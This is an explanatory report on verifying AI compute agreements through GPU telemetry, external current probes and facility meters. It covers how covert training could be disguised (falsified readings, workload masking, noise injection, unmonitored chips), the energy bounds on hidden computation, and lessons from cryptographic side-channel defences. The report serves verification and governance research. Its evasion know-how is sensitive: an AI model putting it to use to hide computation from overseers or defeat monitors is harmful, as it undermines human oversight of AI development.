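# Disguising AI workloads from hardware telemetry and power monitoring

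## What hardware monitors measure and what it means to disguise a workload

Hardware monitoring of AI means working out what a computer is doing from physical signals, such as the electricity it draws, the heat it gives off and how busy its chips are, without reading its code or data. Several proposals for limits on AI training depend on this kind of monitoring because it would let an outside party, the verifier, check compliance without learning the secrets of the company running the computers, the operator. An operator who wanted to break the rules might try to make forbidden work produce the same signals as permitted work. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether this would succeed for AI and what the operator would have to give up to do it, but people who protect cryptographic chips, hunt for hidden cryptocurrency mining or inspect weapons sites have dealt with versions of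 the problem for much longer.

These chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which began as hardware for video games and now do most AI computing. NVIDIA is the main supplier, and nearly all the experiments use its products.

### Why verifiers want to tell training from other work

Training creates an AI model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Inference is using the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Rules meant to restrain AI capabilities tend to target training rather than inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reviews several such proposals, including an international agreement that would monitor and restrict or prohibit training above set thresholds of computing power, but leave inference alone. Anyone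 verifying that agreement would have to know whether a given chip is being used for training or inference.

According to a United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI, computing power, or "compute", attracts regulators because frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and chips can't be copied like files. The best-known compute threshold was in US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about any training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and about their cybersecurity and risk management practices. At 10^15 operations per second, one chip would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand chips would take about four months. The rule relied on self-reporting and lapsed when the White House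 rescinded the order in January 2025.

At the start of December 2026, no US law appears to require anyone to let an outsider monitor what their AI chips compute. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in Congress on 4 December. None had passed, and all three centre on evaluating models. The most relevant is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would let a federal body require companies to stay within limits on the "inputs" to frontier development. Compute is the obvious input to limit, and a limit on it would require some way to check compliance.

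Compute thresholds still appear in draft legislation. Biometric Update reported in October 2025 on a bill that used the same 10^26 figure. The July 2026 text of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power used in training. But the law firm King & Spalding notes that Senator Warner's Secure AI Act relies on a model's capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold. A capability-based rule gives a verifier much less reason to count operations.

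Demand for workload monitoring comes mainly from people planning for an agreement that does not exist yet. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the answer, responded with *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The first claim it lists as worth proving is that a given set of computers is running only inference and no training. The response gives power monitoring a supporting role, alongside network taps and other tools. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify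 many possible agreements without speculative new technology, some with existing hardware and others only after heavy investment.

### What happens in a training step

Monitors might be able to tell training from inference by physical signals because the two involve different computation. During training, a language model takes in a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes these predictions in the forward pass, which runs numbers through the model's layers from input to output. The program then compares the predictions with the actual text. In the backward pass, it traces the error back through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Finally, the optimizer update adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats with the next batch. Some training programs run several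 forward and backward passes before each update, which is called gradient accumulation.

Inference needs only the forward pass. The model is finished, so there is no error to trace back and no weight to change.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a given quantity of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a constraint that no disguise can remove, because an operator can only shift the energy use in time or do less training. The argument is sound but limited, because a power sensor doesn't measure how much text a server processes. An inference server can use as much energy as a training server by processing more text, so the three-to-one ratio helps a verifier only if they have an independent estimate of how much text the machine handled.

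The optimizer update leaves a different kind of trace because it reads and rewrites many weights while doing little arithmetic on each. Memory speed limits it, so the arithmetic units sit partly idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the resulting brief drop in power draw is the feature that makes training stand out most.

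Not all training looks alike, however. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap and very common way to fine-tune an existing model. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Where the model has a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA leaves W alone and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the nearly 17 million in W. The optimizer therefore has far fewer numbers to update, and its quiet spell is correspondingly shorter. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator loses flexibility, since a LoRA run can change the model only in limited ways. LoRA works well for altering an existing model but poorly for training a new frontier model from scratch.

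Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the weights change in response. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* observes that a large share of this computation is inference. Anyone writing a rule that permits inference but forbids training has to decide whether generating these attempts is allowed, since sensor data can't answer that question.

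### Three places to measure

Power, temperature and magnetic field are side channels, physical by-products of computation that reveal something about the workload. Verifiers can measure them on the chip, from outside the chip, or where electricity enters the building.

GPUs already measure their own condition, and these readings are known as on-chip telemetry. On NVIDIA hardware, a software library called NVML supplies them. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once per second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory the program occupies, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Reading them does not slow the work, because the chip collects them anyway, and they do not reveal the model's weights or its training data. A profiler that counts events inside each small program on the chip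 gives far more detail but is more intrusive. Rahman and Tajdari cite overheads of 1,200 to 5,300 per cent for one monitoring scheme built on such a profiler, which is too high for continuous use.

Telemetry has two weaknesses. First, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, the readings refresh tens of times per second, which is too slow to follow rapid changes within a training step. Second, the software that fetches the readings normally belongs to the operator.

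An external sensor, which the verifier owns and fits outside the chip, avoids both problems. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that responds to the magnetic field around a wire, onto the cables feeding a single GPU and took ten million samples a second. Most of the useful signal from AI work was in fluctuations slower than about 20,000 cycles per second, which the probe can easily capture but NVML cannot. But the probe provides only one signal, while the telemetry provides nine, and this type of coil responds only to changes in current, so it could not distinguish a chip drawing a steady 300 watts from one drawing a steady 600. A verifier would benefit from having both kinds of reading. Somebody also has to install external sensors, and the operator has to let that person in. Putting a sensor on a whole rack of servers would require fewer instruments but would add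 many chips' signals together.

The facility meter registers the total power drawn by thousands of chips, along with cooling, lighting and everything else, and a utility's billing meter typically records energy in blocks of many minutes. These readings don't show individual training steps, but they do show the size of the site and the broad pattern of its daily consumption. That can still be very useful. Heavy consumption at an address with no declared data centre is a reason to investigate, and a state can sometimes gather such evidence without the operator's consent. The operator usually runs the meters inside the site, while the utility owns the one at its boundary. Different kinds of work can also remain distinguishable at scale. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud by Patel and colleagues, which found systematic differences between the power patterns of training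 and inference.

Facility-level reporting is also the only one of these that lawmakers are close to asking for, though not for the purpose of identifying workloads. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year. An annual total is almost useless for telling training from inference.

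### Who might hide work, and how

"Operator" can mean either a cloud tenant or the owner of the hardware, and the two have very different powers. A tenant rents time on somebody else's GPUs and chooses what programs to run, but does not control the hardware, the machine's operating system, or the software that divides the machine among customers. The cloud company monitors the tenant, perhaps on a government's behalf. An owner controls all the software, decides what runs when, and has physical possession of the chips. An outside regulator or a foreign inspectorate monitors the owner. Rahman and Tajdari rightly consider the owner harder to monitor.

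An operator with covert work, meaning computation that it runs and does not declare, has three routes open.

One way to disguise a workload is to falsify the reading. Software that reports a chip's power draw could return invented numbers, or replay a recording of permitted work while something else runs. Gargiulo and Kulp say that no improvement to the detector helps against this, since the detector would be examining a signal unconnected to the chip. Rahman and Tajdari assume the hardware guarantees that the operator can neither alter the readings nor feed in false ones, and their results hold only if it does. Part of such a guarantee would be attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running or measuring. Owners of the hardware have much more opportunity to falsify readings than tenants, who have little.

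An operator can disguise a workload by changing the work itself, while the instruments' readings remain accurate. Workload masking alters how or when a program runs so that its physical signals resemble those of permitted work. Noise injection adds activity or electrical variation unrelated to the hidden work to try to obscure its signals. Tenants and owners can use either method, but both tend to involve a tradeoff, usually measured by the throughput penalty, which is the share of training speed the operator gives up for the disguise. With a penalty of one half, the same training run takes twice as long or needs twice as many chips, and the extra chips make the run harder to hide.

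An operator can also move the work to machines that nobody is monitoring. These might be smuggled chips, chips missing from a registry, or chips at a site the operator never declared. Better sensors on declared chips don't address this, so other countermeasures are needed, such as inspections, customs records, intelligence and chip tracking. US legislation has advanced furthest in this area. The Chip Security Act, under consideration in late 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill deals only secondarily with what the chips are doing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which criticised the bill, noted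 that one version would have the Commerce Department assess whether mechanisms to verify a chip's workload are also needed.

Tenants have their own variant, compute structuring, in which they divide one large training run among several cloud companies so that none handles enough to trigger a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that providers could catch this by sharing information. The argument depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines, so it fails if tenants can mask the training there.

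### How researchers score a detector

Detectors come in two broad types. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled recordings to sort workloads into kinds, such as training, inference and everything else. A signature check starts from recordings of the declared work, the computation the operator says it is running, and flags any signal that does not resemble them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify international agreements suggests that a verifier could get such recordings through temporary access to sample workloads at a data centre, and so learn which patterns of power draw and network activity go with innocuous use. Because a signature check needs no examples of forbidden work, it may cope better with an unfamiliar disguise, but it will also flag harmless software upgrades that change the signal.

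A monitor of any type is judged by its detection rate, which is the share of forbidden work it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of permitted work it flags. Researchers often report a single accuracy figure that combines the two, which can be badly misleading when forbidden work is rare. Suppose a verifier watches 10,000 chips, of which ten are secretly training. A monitor with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would flag nine or ten of the chips that are training and about 300 that are not. The verifier can usually reduce false alarms by requiring more certainty before raising an alarm, but the monitor will then detect less forbidden work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for covert training to tolerate more false alarms than a cloud company, which would be accusing its own customers.

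Both rates depend on what the researchers tested. A classifier trained on a particular disguise will generally recognise it again, but this is weak evidence that it would detect a new one. The better experiments therefore use a held-out strategy test, in which the researchers group the known disguises into families, train the detector on all but one family, and measure how well it detects the one left out. This is a much fairer test, although it is still limited to disguises the researchers thought of, and the same people usually devised all the families.

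The hardest case is the white-box operator, who knows how the detector works and can look for its blind spots. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That comparison seems to understate how easily an operator could get this knowledge. They have released their own classifier so that others can attack it, as is common in security research, and an operator facing that classifier or a similar one would not have to steal anything. A treaty partner might well insist on seeing how the detector works before agreeing to its use.

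## How much hidden computation a power reading can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so the total energy a machine consumes limits how many operations it can have performed, however the operator disguises them. A verifier can apply this limit without recognising what kind of work the machine is doing. If the limit were tight enough, the verifier could subtract the energy needed for the declared work and conclude that too little remained for a hidden training run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how tight the limit is, measured it on the A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and found that a power meter alone constrains hidden computation only weakly.

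### Why equal power can mean unequal work

Their calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

P = r × F + P₀

Here P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each operation uses. P₀ is the overhead, the power used for everything other than computing, such as cooling and the current that leaks through idle circuits. The meter measures P, and the verifier wants to know F.

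Suppose the meter reads 300 watts, of which 60 are overhead. The other 240 watts could power 240 trillion operations per second at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 120 trillion at two picojoules each. The power trace would be the same in both cases. A verifier can average out random measurement noise by watching for long enough, but that won't resolve this ambiguity.

The energy per operation varies widely because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch on and off, and some operations involve far more switching than others. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication, the basic calculation in AI, under 60 combinations of conditions. The number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store and multiply each number, changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values in the matrices changed it by a factor of 1.9. Fetching the data from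 the chip's main memory rather than from the small cache beside its processors made only a 4 per cent difference, though they expect a much larger one for programs that spend most of their time moving data. Voltage, which rises with the chip's clock speed, also affects the energy per operation. The computing centre did not let them control the clock, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 based on device physics.

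Other researchers have found the same sensitivity to data. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, saw an A100's power vary by up to 67 per cent when they changed only the numbers in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes later experiments by Gregersen and colleagues in which different data changed the power by nearly 40 per cent while the calculation took the same time, so a verifier could not have detected the change by timing the calculation. The type of operation matters even more. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, estimate that an operation on a GPU's vector units uses roughly 18 times as much energy as one on its matrix units, which do most AI arithmetic.

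Power is still a good guide to how much a chip is computing when the observer already knows the workload. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured almost 3,000 training runs on six GPU models and found that power rose roughly linearly with the rate of useful operations. Fitting one line per GPU predicted power with an average error of about 10 per cent, and fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (how many pieces of text the chip handles at once) reduced the error to about 1 per cent. But at a batch size of one, the chips achieved less than 1.3 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and still drew about 60 per cent as much power as at a batch size of 128, so an observer with only the power reading would have badly overestimated how much they were computing.

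### The formula for the bound

Kimpson and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty as β (beta), the largest amount of covert work that the verifier can't rule out from the power trace, as a share of the machine's capacity. Capacity, or C_max, is the number of operations the machine could perform during the monitoring period at its published top speed in the number format the operator declared. If β is 0.1, the verifier can't rule out that the machine spent up to a tenth of its capacity on undeclared work.

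The verifier starts from what the operator declared. Let h be the fraction of capacity that the declared work used. Each declared operation costs somewhere between r_lo and r_hi joules, and the verifier doesn't know where in that range the true cost falls. A total that honest work could have produced at r_hi is no ground for an accusation. If the work actually cost r_lo, however, there is unexplained energy left over that could have paid for covert work. The overhead adds to this because the verifier knows it only to within some range, whose width in joules is ΔE₀. To be safe, the verifier must assume that all the leftover energy went to covert operations at the lowest price the hardware allows, r_cov. Dividing the leftover energy by that price gives a number of operations, and dividing again by C_max turns it into a share of capacity:

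β_energy = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov · C_max)

Covert work also needs time on the machine. If the declared work occupies a fraction h of the period, covert operations running at the same speed can use at most 1 − h of the machine's capacity. A faster number format would let them exceed that share, so Kimpson and colleagues set the time limit at (1 − h) × γ, where γ is the top speed of the covert format divided by that of the declared one. The final β is the smaller of the energy and time limits.

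Take an invented machine that spends half its capacity on declared work, so h = 0.5. The uncertainty in the cost of a declared operation, r_hi − r_lo, is 0.2 times r_cov, and the overhead term comes to 0.05. Then

β_energy = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.15

The machine is free half the time, so at equal speeds the time limit is 0.5. The energy limit is lower, at 0.15, so up to 15 per cent of the machine's capacity could have gone to covert work. If the verifier halves the uncertainty about the declared work, the bound falls to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.10. It falls by only a third because the overhead is as uncertain as before. If the machine were 90 per cent busy instead, with the original uncertainty, the energy limit would rise to 0.23 but the time limit would drop to 0.10, so β would be 0.10.

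More declared work therefore makes hidden energy use harder to detect but leaves less time for hidden work. Since the operator decides how busy the machine is, Kimpson and colleagues report the worst case over all values of h.

They also assume that the operator can't tamper with the meter and that the declared work really ran. The second assumption is very demanding. If the declared work never ran, the operator could use all the energy and time allotted to it for something else, even on a machine whose declared work would fill its whole capacity. A power meter can't reveal this.

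The bound uses only total energy and ignores how power changes over time. Kimpson and colleagues argue that this pattern would add no information if the energy per operation could vary arbitrarily from moment to moment. They acknowledge that real hardware is more constrained, so a verifier could probably learn more from the full power trace. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) do use the pattern, but to identify the kind of work rather than to measure how much was done.

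### What the A100 measurements gave

For declared work in a 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. To measure the energy used by covert work, they added known amounts of extra computation to a ten-second window and recorded how much the energy rose. The lowest result was 0.51 picojoules per operation. The uncertainty in the energy per declared operation was thus more than twice the energy of a covert operation, compared with a fifth of it in the invented example. A chip with no declared work running drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing, and they widened this range slightly to allow for meter error.

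With these values, β is 1.16 in the worst case. The verifier therefore could not rule out that the machine performed more hidden operations than it could have performed by working openly for the whole period. β can exceed one because an A100's top speed in an 8-bit format is twice its top speed in a 16-bit format. Even the 1.16 figure holds only if the verifier can confirm which number format the declared work used.

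The 1.16 figure is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes the values most favourable to a cheating operator for the energy used by the declared work, the overhead and the energy needed for the covert work, and a real chip may not be able to reach all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested how much computation they could hide from the energy check, and they managed 0.41 of the machine's capacity. For this chip and this kind of check, the true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16, which is far too much for a verifier to tolerate.

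However, both numbers include operations that accomplish nothing. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless for training a model. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a layer of a real language model processing real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much, so the same leftover energy would allow only about a fifth as many operations. The energy limit therefore restricts useful hidden computation much more than the headline figure suggests, although Kimpson and colleagues tested only two configurations of one layer and do not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy.

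Extra information lowers the bound further, as these results from Kimpson and colleagues show. Each row keeps everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier can rely on | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| A trusted meter and a confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Covert work costs at least as much as the language-model layer they tested | 0.071 |
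| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

A verifier can re-run the declared work on its own hardware and measure the energy per operation, rather than allow for a wide range of possible values. Some uncertainty remains because no two machines are identical. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent, so they allowed for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between machines. They did not measure the difference between chip models, firmware or cooling systems. If it were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

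A bigger obstacle is that re-running the work gives the right energy figure only if the verifier's chip runs at the same clock speed, and hence the same voltage, as the operator's chip did. If the verifier doesn't know that speed, the bound stays at about 1, hardly better than before. The chip could provide signed readings of its clock, the facility could lock its clocks by policy, or an antenna near the rack might infer the speed from radio emissions, but Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these is deployable today. The three lower rows in the table therefore describe what a future verifier might achieve.

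The last two rows also depend on assumptions about the operator's behaviour, which the meter can't confirm. It seems reasonable to assume that covert work will be useful, since an operator gains nothing from secretly multiplying zeros. It is less clear how much energy useful work must use. Kimpson and colleagues offer another assumption, that anyone training a frontier model in secret would have to use a 16-bit format because 8-bit integer training would not produce the capability they wanted. This assumption lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work. It may not hold indefinitely, because developers have commercial reasons to make training work in cheaper formats.

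In the bottom row of the table, about 70 per cent of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. A trusted instrument that measured overhead directly could lower the bound to 0.030. For a verifier who had already solved the clock problem, adding this instrument would probably be a better use of resources than learning more about the declared work.

Even a bound of 0.059 could matter at a large site. If it applied equally to every chip in a facility of 100,000, up to the equivalent of 5,900 chips could be doing hidden work. At 10^15 operations per second each, they would take about six and a half months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the former US reporting rule. This is a rough illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues have no bound for a whole facility, which would also depend on how the operator divides the declared work among chips. They also took their readings from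 the A100's own energy counter. A meter on the power cable would include losses in power conversion and cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain and raise β.

### Does training's extra energy give it away?

Rahman and Tajdari are more optimistic about energy monitoring, since they think no disguise can stop training from using three times as much energy per token as inference. A meter records only total energy, though, so the formula for β helps show when their argument works.

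Enskat and Wiesner use the same ratio, counting a training step as three forward passes. The comparison assumes the same model, text, hardware and settings. An operator who claimed to be only running a certain amount of text through a model, but was training on all of it, would use roughly three times the expected energy. A verifier who knew the amount of text and the expected energy per token would almost certainly notice the difference.

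A verifier who doesn't know how much text was processed could easily mistake training for inference. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured models of about four billion parameters on an H200, a newer NVIDIA chip. Reading a long prompt, known as prefill, used 10 to 14 millijoules per token. Training should then use roughly 30 millijoules per token or more. A meter reading of 900 kilojoules could therefore come from training on 30 million tokens at 30 millijoules each or from reading 90 million tokens at 10 millijoules each.

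Knowing the number of tokens isn't enough either, because the energy used per token varies. Prefill is fairly predictable. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports that its energy per token stays constant as the batch size changes, as expected when energy depends on the number of operations. In decode, when the model produces its answer one token at a time, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory at each step, but one read can serve all the users in a batch. Ma and colleagues found that going from one user to 32 cut the energy per generated token more than 20-fold. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that the same model on the same chip used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.312 when solving problems, mainly because the longer answers took up more memory, so the chip could serve fewer users at once. Across many models and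 settings, Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that energy per generated token varied three- to tenfold on a given type of machine.

These differences are often larger than the threefold gap between training and inference, and they can even reverse it. A four-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes up about eight gigabytes, which an H200 needs at least 1.7 milliseconds to read. At the 150 watts or more that Ma and colleagues recorded, generating one token for a single user takes at least a quarter of a joule, several times what training on one token probably takes. An operator that uses unusually high energy per token might be training in secret or just running a chatbot inefficiently.

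Rahman and Tajdari's own tests support the same conclusion. Of the 286 non-training workloads they examined on an H100, about 35 per cent did an amount of arithmetic per byte moved to or from memory that was within the range typical of training. They concluded that a detector has to look at how the signals change over time. In their deployed classifier, the stage that separates training from inference ignores absolute power levels, so its success is not evidence for the energy argument.

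To use the energy argument, a verifier needs a trustworthy record of which model ran, how many tokens it read and generated, and how many requests it handled together. The operator's own logs aren't enough, since an operator hiding training could claim to have served more users than it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes re-running randomly chosen parts of the declared work to check that they give the claimed results, along with constraints that would make it impractical to produce a false record without doing the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust, though guaranteeing that it leaked no secrets might require new hardware or very strict security.

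With such an account, a verifier could make much better use of the meter. Karfakis and colleagues predicted the energy of A100 training and inference runs from a description of the work and published hardware data, without fitting their model to any measured runs. Their predictions were off by 3 to 7 per cent on average. For the single-chip runs, they fixed the clock speed, which an outside verifier can't yet check. If a verifier could match that accuracy at a real site, secret training on half of a machine's capacity would show clearly in the energy total, but training on a few per cent of it could still be mistaken for prediction error.

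## Noise and hiding in cryptographic chips and electricity meters

An operator who can't avoid using energy for training might still try to hide the pattern of that use with noise. Engineers have tried this since the late 1990s to protect smart cards and other chips that hold secret keys. The chip's designer is in the AI operator's position, and an attacker measuring the chip is in the verifier's. Noise usually delays a patient attacker without stopping them, although some of the reasons for this apply only partly to AI.

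### How averaging recovers a key

A chip's power draw depends slightly on the data it is handling, but the effect of a single bit is usually too small to see in one recording. In 1999, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun showed in *Differential Power Analysis* how to detect it by averaging many recordings, or traces. Their main example was DES, a cipher with a 56-bit key that was widely used at the time.

The attacker records a trace of the chip's power use during each of many encryptions and keeps the encrypted outputs. The last round of DES uses the key in groups of six bits, so each group has only 64 possible values. For each value, the attacker calculates what one particular bit inside the chip would have been during every encryption. The attacker then sorts the traces into two sets, according to whether that bit would have been 0 or 1, and subtracts one set's average from the other's. A wrong value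 sorts the traces effectively at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate, while the correct value leaves a spike at the moment when the chip handles that bit.

There are eight groups, so the attacker tests 512 guesses instead of the 281 trillion combinations of those 48 bits, then finds the other eight bits of the key by trial and error. On one smart card, the bit changed the current by about 40 millionths of an ampere. This was several times less than the ordinary variation at that moment, but the change was still clear after 10,000 traces. Kocher and his co-authors had already extracted keys from almost 50 different products.

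### How much delay noise buys

The number of traces an attacker needs follows from how averages behave. Let δ be the difference that the secret bit makes to the power reading, and let σ be the standard deviation of everything else in the reading, which counts as noise. With m traces split evenly into two piles, the random error in the difference between the piles' averages has a standard deviation of

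2σ/√m

The attacker will want δ to be some multiple k of this error, perhaps five, before trusting the result. Setting δ equal to k × 2σ/√m and solving for m gives

m = 4k²σ²/δ²

The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. If the bit is 0 as often as it is 1, the signal always lies δ/2 above or below its average, so its variance is δ²/4 and the SNR is δ²/4σ². The formula then becomes

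m = k²/SNR

With k at five and an SNR of 0.01, the attacker needs 2,500 traces. Doubling the noise's standard deviation cuts the SNR to 0.0025 and raises the number to 10,000. Halving the signal has the same effect.

This result assumes that the noise is unrelated to the secret and changes independently from one trace to the next. The noise also has to be large to begin with. Zhang, Vega and Taylor (2016), in *Power Side Channels in Security ICs*, give a formula for a related attack, which measures the correlation between the chip's actual power and the power each guess predicts. Noise divides that correlation by

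√(1 + 1/SNR)

When the noise is much weaker than the signal, the factor by which it scales the correlation is close to one, and a little more noise hardly matters. When the noise dominates, the correlation is proportional to the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and the number of traces needed for an attack grows as 1/SNR.

Enough noise can therefore make an attack impractical, especially if chip designers also limit how many traces an attacker can collect. Kocher and colleagues suggest counting how often the chip uses a key and changing the key regularly, so that an attacker has to start again. Forcing an observer to start again is harder in AI training. The operator could vary the steps somewhat, but a long run has to repeat the same basic cycle many times.

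### Noise that an observer can remove

Noise often has structure, and an observer who works out that structure can remove the noise much faster than by averaging. If the noise occupies different frequencies from the signal, an ordinary frequency filter is enough. In *Programmable Ring Oscillator (PRO)*, Yao, Kiaei and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier chips for generating noise at one fixed frequency, which shows up as a sharp peak that an attacker can find and filter out. Their circuit varies the frequency at random, and in a test with 50,000 traces it greatly reduced a standard statistical measure of leakage, though they did not try to recover the key. They acknowledge that an attacker with good enough equipment could measure the noise source separately and subtract it.

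Disturbing the timing has similar weaknesses. Some chips insert dummy operations or shuffle the order of real ones so that the traces no longer line up. According to Zhang and his co-authors, dummy operations often draw so little power that an attacker can recognise them and cut them out, and pattern matching can put shuffled segments back in order. In one simulation they review, randomly changing the chip's speed and voltage also failed to protect the key. The attackers worked out the clock speed from the power spikes and the voltage from the clock speed, then corrected for both.

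Moradi, Mischke and Paar (2011), in *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware*, found that defences including shuffling and added noise increased the number of traces an attacker needed. Asghar, Becher and Ziener (2025), in *Backing the Wrong Horse*, say that averaging or pattern matching is often enough to undermine such defences. They propose adding a fixed distortion, which averaging doesn't remove, to make a wrong key look more plausible than the right one. In their tests, about 3,000 traces were enough to recover part of the key from an unprotected chip, while about 46,000 were not enough for the distorted one. However, they tested the distortion only against the standard model of how chips leak, and an attacker who knew about it could presumably build a better model.

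Kocher and his co-authors warned that several vulnerable products had passed security reviews because the reviewers used naive data processing. Similarly, a disguise for AI training that defeats a simple detector might fail against a better one.

### Hiding and cryptographic masking

All these defences are forms of hiding, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by adding noise or weakening the signal. A designer can weaken the signal by making the chip draw nearly the same power whatever data it handles, or by placing circuits between the chip and its power supply to smooth out variations in power draw.

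Researchers have built and attacked several such designs. One chip in the survey by Zhang and colleagues used balanced logic, which pairs every circuit with one that does the opposite, so that the pair should always draw the same power. Another drew its power through switched capacitors, tiny energy stores that take turns supplying the chip. *High Efficiency Power Side-Channel Attack Immunity using Noise Injection* (Das, Maity and colleagues, 2017) used simulations to compare noise alone with a design that suppresses the signal about 400-fold and then adds a little noise.

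| Defence | Cost | Result of the attack | Same attack without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced logic | About 3 times the area and 4 times the power | 11 of 16 key bytes leaked, after 255,000 traces on average | About 2,000 traces per byte |
| Switched capacitors | 7% more area, 33% more power, half the speed | No leak in 10 million traces | Key found with 10,000 traces |
| Noise alone (simulated) | About 370% more current | No leak in 50,000 traces | One key byte found with about 1,000 traces |
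| Suppression, then noise (simulated) | About 36% more power | No leak in 50,000 traces | One key byte found with about 1,000 traces |

The "no leak" results show only that the attack failed within the number of traces tried. Noise alone required more than ten times as much extra power as suppressing the signal before adding noise, because the noise must be large relative to the remaining signal.

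Balanced logic leaked because no manufacturer can make the two halves of each pair exactly alike. The protection from hiding can also vary a great deal between copies of the same design. Zhang and his co-authors describe a batch of chips from a single wafer, with capacitors built in beside the logic. Some resisted attack well, while others had almost no protection. The designers traced the difference to how they had wired the chips into their packages.

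Cryptographic masking works differently, by randomising the data. Suppose the secret is a single bit, a. The chip generates a random bit, r, and computes

b = a ⊕ r

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The chip then works with b and r and never handles a directly. Each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time whatever a is, so the average power at the moment when the chip handles either one tells the attacker nothing. An attacker has to combine readings from two moments in the same trace, which is harder. Designers can split the secret into more shares to make it harder still.

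Mathematicians have proved that cryptographic masking protects an idealised circuit. Real circuits briefly pass through unintended states when some inputs arrive before others, and Zhang and his co-authors report that these glitches can still reveal the secret. Even so, masking is a much stronger approach than adding noise because it removes the simplest signal.

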